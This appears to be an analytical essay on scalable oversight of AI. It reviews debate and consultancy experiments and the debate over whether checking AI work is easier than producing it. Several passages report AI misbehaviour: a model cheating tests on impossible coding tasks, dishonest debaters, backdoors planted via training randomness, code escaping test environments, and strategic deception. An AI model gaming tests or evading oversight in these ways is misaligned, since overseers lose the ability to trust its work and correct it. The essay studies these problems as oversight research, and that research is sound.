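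Each experiment had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues left out of each set of results one person who had scored so high without help. One got 84 per cent of the exam questions right and the other got 89 per cent of the story questions right. The researchers could not rule out cheating, but thought that the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading. If so, one had the knowledge and the other had the reading speed that the experiments meant participants to lack.

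On its own, the assistant scored at most 66 per cent on the exam questions and 67 per cent on the stories, and people working with it did better than either could alone. With the stories, they asked it for quotations and then searched for them in the text. With the exam questions, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, and often asked about each option separately to look for contradictions. They still sometimes accepted confident false claims because they didn't know enough to doubt them.

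The participants' confidence shows a similar difference. Bowman and colleagues measured how far, on average, people's stated confidence was from their accuracy. With the assistant's help, this distance fell from 17 to 7 points on the stories but rose from 6 to 12 on the exam questions. One would expect this if people could check the assistant's claims about a story but not its claims about a specialist subject. However, each experiment had only four participants, so this is weak evidence.

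Parrish and colleagues gave their judges a time limit that Bowman and colleagues describe as roughly similar to their own. In one experiment, two people each made a single argument to the judge, and in another, each had two turns. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither kind of debate significantly improved the judges' accuracy. People talking to Bowman and colleagues' assistant could ask for exactly the passage they needed, which may explain why they gained more, but the two studies differed in too many ways to be sure.

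### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues used stories from the same set but did not let the judges read them. Two debaters who had the story argued for different answers. Most of the participants belonged to New York University's debating team. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of software-verified quotations. On average, the two debaters could show the judge at most 1.8 per cent of the story in each round.

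The judge's ignorance of the story would disappear if the debate went on long enough for the debaters to quote all of it. Michael and colleagues therefore charged judges for each extra round. If *p* is the probability that a judge finally gives to the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

An honest judge who is 90 per cent sure expects to score 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = −0.469, before any deduction for rounds. Another round is worth its deduction if it would make the judge 92 per cent sure, which raises the expected score by 0.067, but not if it would make the judge only 91 per cent sure, which raises it by 0.033. Under this rule, judges give up points to learn more, much as Townsend's investor pays for an audit.

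Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, even though debates used only 61 per cent as much quoted text. In debates, 46 per cent of the judges' errors occurred because the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in consultancy, 52 per cent occurred because the consultant kept the relevant evidence from the judge. Many of the errors therefore occurred because evidence did not reach the judge. When GPT-4 was the debater or consultant, debate had no advantage.

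Khan and colleagues found an advantage with AI debaters, using GPT-4 Turbo and choosing the most persuasive of 16 attempts at each argument. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked whether it was genuine, and judges were told to trust only genuine ones. AI judges who could read the whole story scored 92.5 per cent, and debate closed about 62 per cent of the gap between that score and the score of AI judges answering blind. Human judges scored 88 per cent after debate. People who had the story scored 89 per cent in earlier research, but they would probably have done better on the clearer questions that Khan and colleagues selected.

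AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The quotations may have mattered more than the arguments, though. Kenton and colleagues point out that in one of Khan and colleagues' tests, judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Extra rounds of debate did not help, which suggests that rebuttals added little.

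Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak sides differ only in access to information. They also say that their results depend on verified evidence. If software had not checked the quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not have found out.

### Nine tasks, with and without an article

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps when nothing is hidden. They took nine sets of questions and reduced each question to two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases, and the same model and three weaker ones served as judges.

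- **Three tasks with a hidden article:** the QuALITY stories, questions about Wikipedia articles, and GPQA questions with an expert's explanation that only the debaters could see.
- **Five tasks without an article:** MMLU, the ordinary GPQA questions, arithmetic problems, logic puzzles, and questions that invite common misconceptions.
- **One task with images:** college-level questions that both the judge and the debaters could see in full.

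GPQA appears in two versions, and the judge sees the same kind of question in both. In the ordinary version, the debaters have to work out the chemistry or physics, and the judge has to assess their reasoning. In the other, the debaters have an expert's written explanation of the right answer and only have to quote the relevant part. Adding the explanation turns a test that depends on skill into one that depends mostly on access to a text, although the judge still has to understand the quotation.

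The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone, without the article.

| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Tasks without an article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, gained nothing from debate even when the debaters had an article to quote from. Kenton and colleagues think it was too weak to learn much from the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it had no disadvantage on the tasks without an article. The two judges between them in capability are closest to the situation scalable oversight is meant for, and debate helped them a little or not at all. On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference.

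Every judge did best on the hidden-article tasks when it could read the article, with no debate. Kenton and colleagues say that matching or beating this score would have been a strong result for debate, but debate scored lower. A judge who can read and understand the evidence is better off reading it, so debate is mainly useful when the judge cannot get to the evidence or has no time to read it.

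Debate beat consultancy more widely, on tasks both with and without an article. But this is a weak test, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. In the open version, where the consultant picks its side, it chose correctly in 88 per cent of questions with a hidden article and 84 per cent of those without. A judge who always accepted its answer would be right just as often, but would never catch an error. The judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. They were much better at noticing a wrong choice when a second debater argued the other side, though they also rejected more right ones.

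Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that involved no article and in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had reached the wrong verdict. Half were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these 12 the judge had made a logical mistake, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. By contrast, when Khan and colleagues' human judges were wrong, the usual problem was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In the logic puzzles, presenting the evidence better would not have helped, because the judge already had everything it needed and failed to use it.

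### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues found clear gains without hiding any information. A model proposes an answer to a problem and argues for it, and a second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. In the comparison condition, the first model argues for its own answer and there is no critic. This is a fairer baseline than forcing a consultant to defend wrong answers.

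They measured the verdicts with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. It is the average of two scores:

F1 for correct answers = right acceptances / (right acceptances + half of all mistakes)

F1 for incorrect answers = right rejections / (right rejections + half of all mistakes).

Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts everything is right 70 per cent of the time, but has an F1 score of 0.82 on the correct answers and 0 on the incorrect ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge who accepts 60 of the correct answers and rejects 20 of the incorrect ones is right 80 per cent of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

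Elasky and colleagues also examined the explanations for some of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising the models' output.

| Problems | Maker and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
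| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The changes in the last two rows are not statistically significant. The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because those instructions improved the judge's performance without a critic.

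In the three pairings where debate helped, false acceptance fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic typically gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that the proposed rule does not fit. As with Heawood's map, the judge could not find the flaw alone but had enough skill to confirm it. On the programming problems, the researchers also tried a second consultant instead of a critic. This didn't close the gap, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit.

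Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at classifying answers than a judge that sees only the problem and the answer, and the judge must treat the critic's claims as something to check. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate had no effect, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone.

Their result also shows that a gap between making and checking is not enough for debate to help. In every pairing, including the two where debate did not help, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them. It solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems and correctly judged 76 to 91 per cent of answers. That gap did not help a judge who had nothing to learn from the critic or did not check what it said.

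Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A measure unrelated to debate would still have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. The researchers also compared several possible explanations, which makes it easier to find one that fits. The grid puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, so the researchers could not separate the critic's advantage from broader differences in capability.

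Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. The judge was in effect relying on the critic's ability to classify answers, and would presumably have missed whatever the critic missed. Later rebuttals made almost no difference, as the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases when it saw only the critic's opening statement.

### People without expertise

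Carro and colleagues tested human judges on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, and each person judged one debate. The study had 507 human participants across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

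The judges in the debate group started below 50 per cent partly because the researchers had chosen people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The published percentages fit 38 correct judges out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. Debate therefore corrected 15 more people than it misled, but final accuracy was not high. Ninety-two people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about one time in eleven. The debate group also had more room to improve than the consultancy group, which started ten points higher.

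*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

In both studies the judges mostly lacked publicly available facts, which counts here as a lack of skill. The lack is mild, because someone who has never heard of mirror life can probably follow an article about it, while learning to follow a proof in algebraic geometry may take years. The results are good evidence that debate can help people with unfamiliar subjects, but weaker evidence about whether it can help with reasoning they could not follow.

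Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. When the researchers planted no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop was not quite significant, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The two larger models could already answer most of the questions, so they had little missing knowledge for debate to supply.

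### Letting the stronger models settle it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that hiding information is a poor stand-in for a difference in capability, because even a well-informed judge can fall for a sophisticated falsehood. They tested weaker AI judges on expert-level questions where two stronger models had given different answers. The judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time in ordinary debates, and 62.1 per cent of the time with the researchers' alternative, in which the two models looked for the point their disagreement depended on and either could adopt the other's answer.

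Most of the work of checking may have moved to the stronger models, however. Suppose that they agree on the right answer half the time, agree on a wrong one 20 per cent of the time and otherwise still disagree. A judge who accepts whatever they agree on and tosses a coin when they disagree is right

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 65 per cent

of the time, without understanding any of the arguments. These numbers are invented, but Jiang and colleagues' own analysis similarly implies that when the models usually reach agreement, accuracy depends mainly on them and only weakly on the judge. They assume that the models generally reason reliably and follow instructions, and say that their method is as vulnerable as debate to models that are fundamentally dishonest.

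### What carries over from a hidden text?

Khan and colleagues' judges could answer most of the questions once they had the story, so the experiment did not require any skill they lacked. The debaters' job was to find the few sentences that mattered and show them to the judges. The experiment shows that two opposing debaters can deliver evidence to a judge who can use it, but not that a judge can assess reasoning beyond their own skill.

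This still covers a good deal of real oversight. A manager may understand any line of an AI agent's activity log but not have time to read 10,000 of them. If two systems argue about whether the agent deleted a customer's files, one can quote the line that records the deletion. The manager then needs to know that the quotation is genuine and that the log is reliable. The experiments guaranteed this by having software check every quotation against a fixed text.

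Hidden-story experiments hardly test the assumption behind Debate Query Complexity, that the judge can assess a single disputed step, because reading a sentence from a story is easy. In a dispute about a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, software can confirm that a debater has quoted line 40 accurately, but the judge still has to work out whether line 40 follows from line 39.

Hidden texts also help researchers because the judge cannot fall back on background knowledge, especially when the text is fiction. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) use the design for this reason in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. In 91 per cent of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent, so a later improvement almost certainly came from the debate. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, had to record each person's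 prior beliefs and allow for them.

A hidden text also stays hidden from a more capable judge, so researchers who withhold a newly written story can use the same design with any model. If they rely on a weak judge instead, they have to find harder questions whenever the available models improve, as happened with GPQA. Researchers who withhold the story can also let another group of judges read it, which shows how much of the remaining error has a cause other than missing evidence.

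The best design would vary the judges' skill and their access to the text separately. Researchers could give the same questions to strong and weak judges, with and without the text, and hold debates in all four conditions. If debate helped only the judges who had not seen the text, it would be delivering evidence. If it also helped weak judges who had read the text and had plenty of time, it would be making up for some of their missing skill. Kenton and colleagues came close by using GPQA with and without an expert explanation, but they held no debates for judges who could read the explanation. Elasky and colleagues tested weak judges who could see everything, and their three successful pairings are the best evidence here that debate can make up for missing skill, though the judge still had to be able to check the critic's objection.

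## Where do arguments about AI oversight pass from one sense to another?

The term "scalable oversight" covers both sandwiching and debate experiments, even though the judge lacks time in some, expertise in others and evidence in others. Its meaning has changed since 2016, and well-known arguments about oversight mix the three senses in similar ways.

### What "scalable oversight" has meant

When Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" in 2016, the problem was cost, in the sense of the time that checking takes. Their cleaning robot's objective is how happy a user would be with the office after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper assumes that the user would reach the right verdict given the hours, so its main proposal aims to save labour. The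 robot sees its true reward on only a small share of its attempts and learns which quick checks predict it. One suggested experiment reveals the reward on a random 10 per cent of attempts and tests whether the system still learns nearly as quickly.

The 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues is mainly about skill, because it concerns systems that may outperform people. They cite the 2016 paper for the idea of supervision that stays reliable once models pass human-level performance, but that paper's discussion of scalable oversight doesn't mention human-level performance. They also want oversight to work when models know important things that people don't, or are trying to mislead people.

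*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes the change explicit. It says that with artificial general intelligence, scalable oversight is "no longer an issue of data efficiency or human effort", because at some point people will be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, uses "scalable oversight" for both problems. Its examples of work that is hard to evaluate are book summaries, complex code and weather forecasts. These differ too, since a reader with a free week can compare a summary with the book, and anyone can check a forecast by waiting.

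The word "scalable" makes the shift easy to miss, because oversight can scale to more decisions or to more capable systems. Arbital's *Scalable AI control* uses the word in the second way, calling for methods that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems improve. The alignment researcher Jan Leike also focuses on capability in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not grow with AI progress, so people will need AI to help them evaluate.

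A method can reduce the time spent on review without helping reviewers recognise flaws. Suppose a careful review takes three hours and a system makes 10,000 attempts. Learning from reviews of only 1,000 attempts would save 27,000 hours. But if reviewers cannot recognise a certain flaw even after three hours, they will misjudge every attempt that has it, however many they review.

### Leike's examples, one by one

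Leike made a detailed case that evaluation is easier than generation in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, which he wrote in 2022. OpenAI planned to have AI systems produce alignment research and people evaluate it, so the claim carried much of the plan's weight. He supports it with five kinds of example:

| Example | What people can check | Main gap | What the checker already has |
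| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NP problems | A proposed solution | Cost | The full problem and its rules |
| Sports and games | Who is winning | Skill | A score or another visible sign |
| Smartphones | Which phone is better | Skill | The phone, and other buyers' reviews |
| Employees | Who does the job well | Cost | Often experience of the job, and months of results |
| Conference papers | Which to accept | Cost | Training in the field |

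The sports example shows that spectators can judge players far more skilled than they are. Doing so saves no time, because watching a match takes as long as playing one. Leike says that spectators can judge players in any sport worth watching, since otherwise it would have no audience. That explains why the example works, but it also makes the example weak evidence about other kinds of work. People chose these sports partly because outsiders can follow them, which is not why anyone chose alignment research.

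A smartphone buyer can judge how the phone feels and how long the battery lasts without an engineer's skill or the factory's trade secrets, but can't easily tell whether the software leaks private data. Leike mentions a similar problem with dietary supplements. Few buyers have the laboratory equipment to test what is in a pill, and poor products often fill the market where regulation is light.

His argument about employees relies on competition. Companies can't stay competitive if they spend as much effort judging work as doing it, and a company that couldn't tell good work from bad would promote and dismiss people at random. So companies must be able to learn something useful about the quality of work with less effort than it takes to do it. This doesn't show that managers can judge work they don't understand, because many of them used to do the same job.

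The example closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviews of three hours each. By his figures, separate committees judging the same papers still agreed on 77 per cent of their decisions. But the reviewers are researchers who write such papers, so the comparison is evidence of a gap in cost but little evidence of one in skill.

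Agreement between committees also doesn't show that their decisions are right, and 77 per cent is lower than it sounds. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Two committees that decided at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5 per cent of them. With 77 per cent agreement, each committee would reject 46 per cent of the papers that the other accepted. The reviews are informative, as Leike says, but someone who needed to be sure a particular paper was sound would want much more than 12 hours of review.

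### Leike's counterexamples and caveats

Leike's two counterexamples both concern knowledge. One is the signature, and the other is a picture of a dog that somebody has encrypted or hashed (reduced to a short code by a fixed rule). Encrypting or hashing the picture is easy, but recognising that the result came from a picture of a dog is very hard. If that person hands over the original picture and any key, the check takes a moment.

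He cautions that work designed to fool the checker may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. For instance, a person who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor in a model. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick lacks the skill to look for it, and even one who has heard of it needs to know where the random numbers came from.

The other caveat concerns code that reviewers are afraid to run because it might break out of its test environment. Leike thinks rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. Reviewers can't use the check that needs the least skill, which is to run the program and see what happens.

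At first, Leike's plan needs little more than a difference in cost between doing work and checking it. He wants AI systems that can speed up alignment research while human researchers evaluate the results, and the NeurIPS and employee examples suggest that experts can review more work than they could produce. Once the work goes beyond what the reviewers could have done, the plan also needs checking to take less skill than doing. His evidence for this comes from sports and smartphones, where laypeople judge by a visible result, but alignment research offers no such result. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that nobody can safely deploy an advanced system in a high-stakes setting to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and then have to judge what the results mean.

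Leike accepts that his examples do not prove the principle for alignment research, but thinks they point strongly towards it. The examples best support the claim that people who could have done the work can review it with less effort than doing it would take.

### Wei's answer key

Jason Wei's 2025 list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also starts with cost. Besides Sudoku, it includes BrowseComp, a set of questions that can require searching hundreds of websites to answer. Checking an answer is often much quicker, because the checker can search directly for whether it meets the conditions. Wei also says that following someone else's data-processing program takes as long as writing one.

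Wei then observes that people can make checking easier relative to doing the task by completing some of the work in advance, which moves his argument from cost to knowledge. His examples include the answer key to a competition problem and test cases that let people check a program quickly. In both cases the task stays the same, but the checker gains information that somebody had to work to produce.

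His "verifier's law" holds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Solutions can get graded scores, not just pass or fail.

Conditions 2 and 3 are about cost. A check can be fast and cheap and still fail condition 4 because the checker lacks a necessary skill or fact.

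Oversight often concerns questions that have no answer key yet. One of Wei's examples, fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, can be checked without an answer key. A computer can confirm that a new arrangement fits and measure the larger hexagon. This shows whether one arrangement is better than another, but not whether it is the best possible.

### Wentworth's refrigerator

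Wentworth's disagreement with Christiano shows a different ambiguity. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guesses that many of their differences come from Christiano's belief that verifying solutions is generally easy. If it were, people could safely delegate work to others who know more than they do, including AI systems.

Wentworth argues against this using objects in his own house. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and were worth paying to fix. He didn't know to look for them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. A badly positioned screen, for example, can give him a sore neck hours later, and it takes some thought to work out why. He likewise expects much of the alignment research that people delegate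 to AI to be bad in ways they don't notice, though he thinks delegating most of it might still succeed.

One commenter replies that Wentworth has changed the claim. Christiano and his defenders say that verification is *easier* than generation, but Wentworth attacks the claim that it is *easy*. On this view, hidden flaws in a refrigerator would count against Christiano's claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing them. Another commenter says they can tell that a water bottle is watertight and that a pepper grinder grinds pepper, but could not make either. Others say that Wentworth has misdescribed Christiano. According to one of them, Christiano thinks hiring is difficult because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job.

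Wentworth answers that people can delegate whatever they can check, but can rarely check everything that matters to them. When a commenter accuses him of moving from "some properties are hard to verify" to "most important properties are", he says he needs only one property that people can't verify and that their survival depends on. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether it builds another AI.

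### Easier than making, or easy enough to rely on?

Christiano's defenders argue that checking is easier than making, while Wentworth argues that people may still be unable to check well enough. Both can be right, as they were in the case of the patient judging a surgeon's plan. The refrigerator example doesn't refute the claim that checking is easier, but that claim doesn't show that a buyer or an overseer can check well enough.

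How reliable checking needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a product needs ten properties, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being faulty, and the buyer can check nine of them perfectly. Without any checks, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With the nine checks, it is 5 per cent. Most people would accept that risk when buying a refrigerator, but few would accept it for a system whose failure could kill everyone. The true risk may be higher than 5 per cent, since a maker competing on the nine properties buyers can check has little reason to spend money on the tenth.

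The discussion also mixes the three senses. One commenter lists everyday problems that he says fall outside NP because nobody can easily verify a solution:

- **A contractor's program:** stating the requirements precisely enough for a formal check takes at least as much work as writing the program. The obstacle is mainly cost.
- **A medical paper:** the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show whether its main result is right. The obstacle is knowledge.
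- **One part of a failed product:** a hundred people each built a part, and the worker who made one of them can't tell whether it caused the failure. The obstacle is again knowledge, and getting it would take an expensive investigation.
- **The best refrigerator for the buyer's own long-term values:** the buyer cannot say precisely what those values are.

Another commenter objects that this relies on two meanings of the word "problem". Counting the solutions of a logical formula is hard in the computer scientist's sense, but trying every possibility would eventually work. Nobody can describe even a slow method for finding the refrigerator that best fits values the buyer can't state. More computing power wouldn't help the buyer, so an argument based on NP has no bearing on the choice.

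Whether checking is easier than doing can also depend on the size of the job. One programmer in the discussion says that if a colleague takes over the next step of his work, he gets lost and would rather have done it himself. He can review a colleague's finished code for errors much faster than he could have written it. But he often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the whole project, which isn't in the code.

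The commenter who said that Wentworth had changed the claim also thinks the case for delegation doesn't depend much on verification. The commenter argues that by the time people have to align AI systems four times as smart as themselves, they will already have systems twice as smart as they are. If those systems are aligned, their help improves the odds, and if they are misaligned, more research by humans alone is unlikely to change much. This argument assumes that people can't change the pace of AI progress. If they can slow it down, they need to know whether the systems are aligned, which requires checking the systems themselves.

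### Which alignment research can people evaluate?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks at different kinds of alignment research separately. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), distinguishes three:

| Kind | Example | How people evaluate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number go up" | Reducing how often a model flatters its user | Measure again |
| Normal science | Experiments on how a model's internals work | Interpret the results, make predictions and test them |
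| Conceptual research | An overall strategy for making AI safe | Think and argue about it |

He is fairly optimistic about normal science. Physics and biology have made clear progress, which he attributes to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematics. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people have a weak record of settling questions in philosophy, futurism and politics by argument alone. The boundary between the two can move, as early proposals for debate were conceptual when nobody could test them, but some can now be tested by experiment.

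A recent case fits the optimistic end of his scale. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. The researchers judged the agents' methods mostly by safety benchmarks, and the best method for reducing deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate test of behaviour over several turns of conversation. Running such tests takes far less expertise than inventing the methods. It is harder to work out whether the tests measure what people care about, and a benchmark score can't show this.

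Carlsmith also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study string theory or look into the professors who wrote it, and people usually do some of both. Readers of a colleague's research often have good reason to think that the colleague was trying to get it right. They may lack that reason with an AI system, and then they have to learn more from the text alone. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time by default.

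This weakens one of Leike's supporting arguments. He says that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else. But a person's colleagues can draw on knowledge of how the work came about, so convincing them may be easier than checking an AI system's proposal.

Carlsmith doubts that help from AI can make up for every lack of skill. He suspects that a huge team of average online crowdworkers would fail to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the task into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it. Human string theorists might be in the same position with superhuman research. He aims only to automate research at the level of the best human experts, which other experts have a much better chance of evaluating.

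He therefore suggests starting with empirical research and using it to improve evaluation of the rest. Automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, on how models generalise and on reading their internal states. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong objects that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. If so, empirical research includes some of the conceptual work that is harder to evaluate, and developers can't entirely postpone the problem of evaluating it.

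Even if every experiment is sound, somebody still has to do the conceptual work of combining the results into a judgement about whether a system is safe, and the errors in different results may have a common cause. Suppose that five safety tests each pass a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. All five pass it one time in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they all fail for the same reason. A reviewer could check each test carefully, find no mistake, and still underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing methods of scalable oversight can break a large question into smaller ones but have no good solution to the problem of shared errors.

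### Can a mixed list of examples still support the claim?

Leike could accept every label in the table of his examples and still deny that he has confused the three senses. He points out that people in many unrelated fields judge work they could not or would not have done themselves, and he does not infer a gap in skill from a gap in cost. The variety of his examples could be a strength, because a pattern that appears in mathematics, shops and offices probably has a general cause.

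Checking is often easier than doing, probably because the maker has to search through many possibilities while the checker looks at one. That would explain why checks are often quick and why following an argument takes less skill than finding it, but it gives no reason to expect the checker to know what the maker knows. The pattern is therefore decent evidence about cost, weaker evidence about skill and hardly any evidence about private information.

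A better reply for Leike's defenders is that oversight doesn't require a gap in all three senses. The clerk who re-adds a column of figures succeeds without any gap. If reviewing research takes much less time than doing it, and a developer can hire experts and open its records to them, a gap in cost may be enough for the plan. Leike similarly thinks that people with AI assistants have an advantage over equally smart AIs doing the work, as long as evaluation is easier.

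This reply keeps the plan viable, but the plan then depends on the help evaluators get. A developer can't learn from a general principle about evaluation whether the right experts exist or whether the records are complete. The experts do exist for research at the level of today's best scientists. Beyond that level, much of the help has to come from AI critics, and the developer needs some reason to trust them.

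### The argument with each sense named

Without the word "easier", the argument for relying on people's checks of AI work needs six premises:

1. **Standard:** people can say, or at least recognise, what makes the work acceptable, and they know how much false acceptance they can tolerate.
2. **Cost:** they have enough time, labour and computation to check the work to that standard. If they check only a sample, they can bear the harm from errors in the rest.
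3. **Skill:** the checkers can find the errors that matter, or someone who can find them has a reason to point them out and the checkers can assess what they hear.
4. **Knowledge:** the checkers have, or can get, every fact about the case that the verdict depends on.
5. **Selection:** premises 2 to 4 still hold for work that training or competition has selected for passing the check.
6. **Action:** people reject work that fails, even when rejecting it is inconvenient.

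If all six premises are true, people can rely on the work that passes. None of them is that checking is easier than making. A gap in cost makes premise 2 more likely, and a gap in skill does the same for premise 3, but a developer could establish either premise directly by testing the checkers on work whose quality is known.

The disagreements can also be matched to particular premises. Leike's NeurIPS figures bear on premise 2, and his example of sports fans bears on premise 3. His example of a signature is a warning about premise 4, and his example of a hidden backdoor is a warning about premises 3 to 5. Wentworth mostly doubts premises 1 and 3, since he thinks that delegators often don't understand what they want or know what to look for. In Carlsmith's example of crowdworkers, premise 3 fails however many workers there are.

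For Anthropic's automated researchers, premise 2 is easy to satisfy, because a computer can rerun the benchmarks. Premise 1, that a better score means a safer model, is the doubtful one. For an overall judgement of a system's safety, premise 3 is at least as doubtful, since experts may not see which errors the pieces of evidence share.

### Matching the remedy to the shortfall

Each shortfall has its own remedies, and they are poor substitutes for one another:

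| The checker lacks | What helps | What the remedy depends on | What helps little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time, labour or computation | Checking a random sample, automating routine checks, asking for clearer work | A check that is accurate when somebody carries it out | Access to yet more documents |
| Skill | Critics who point to specific errors, experts, smaller steps | Checkers who can assess the objection, and critics with a reason to raise it | More hours from the same people |
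| Knowledge | Access to records and systems, disclosure by the maker, audits | Records that exist and that the maker cannot alter | More experts without access |

Sampling suits work where errors are common and each does limited harm. It does little to catch the single fatal flaw that worries Wentworth, just as the company would probably miss a single wrong label if it checked only its 100 known photographs. Automation can check every item, provided someone has worked out how to recognise the flaw.

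A remedy for one shortfall can also create another. METR's staff inside Anthropic gained access and then had more to read than six people could manage. Bringing in experts uses their scarce time, and an AI critic gives the checker one more source to assess. A developer that opens its records therefore needs enough people to read them, and one that adds a critic has to test whether its objections are sound.

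When a check fails, the developer can find out what was missing by changing one thing at a time. Suppose reviewers approve an AI-written experiment that later turns out to be faulty. The developer could give similar reviewers, who have not heard about the fault, the same material and an extra week to study it. It could also give a specialist the same material for the original length of time, and give a third group of ordinary reviewers the full logs. If only the specialist finds the fault, more reviewers of the original kind would not have helped. If only the group with the logs finds it, the developer should first make sure that reviewers get the logs next time.
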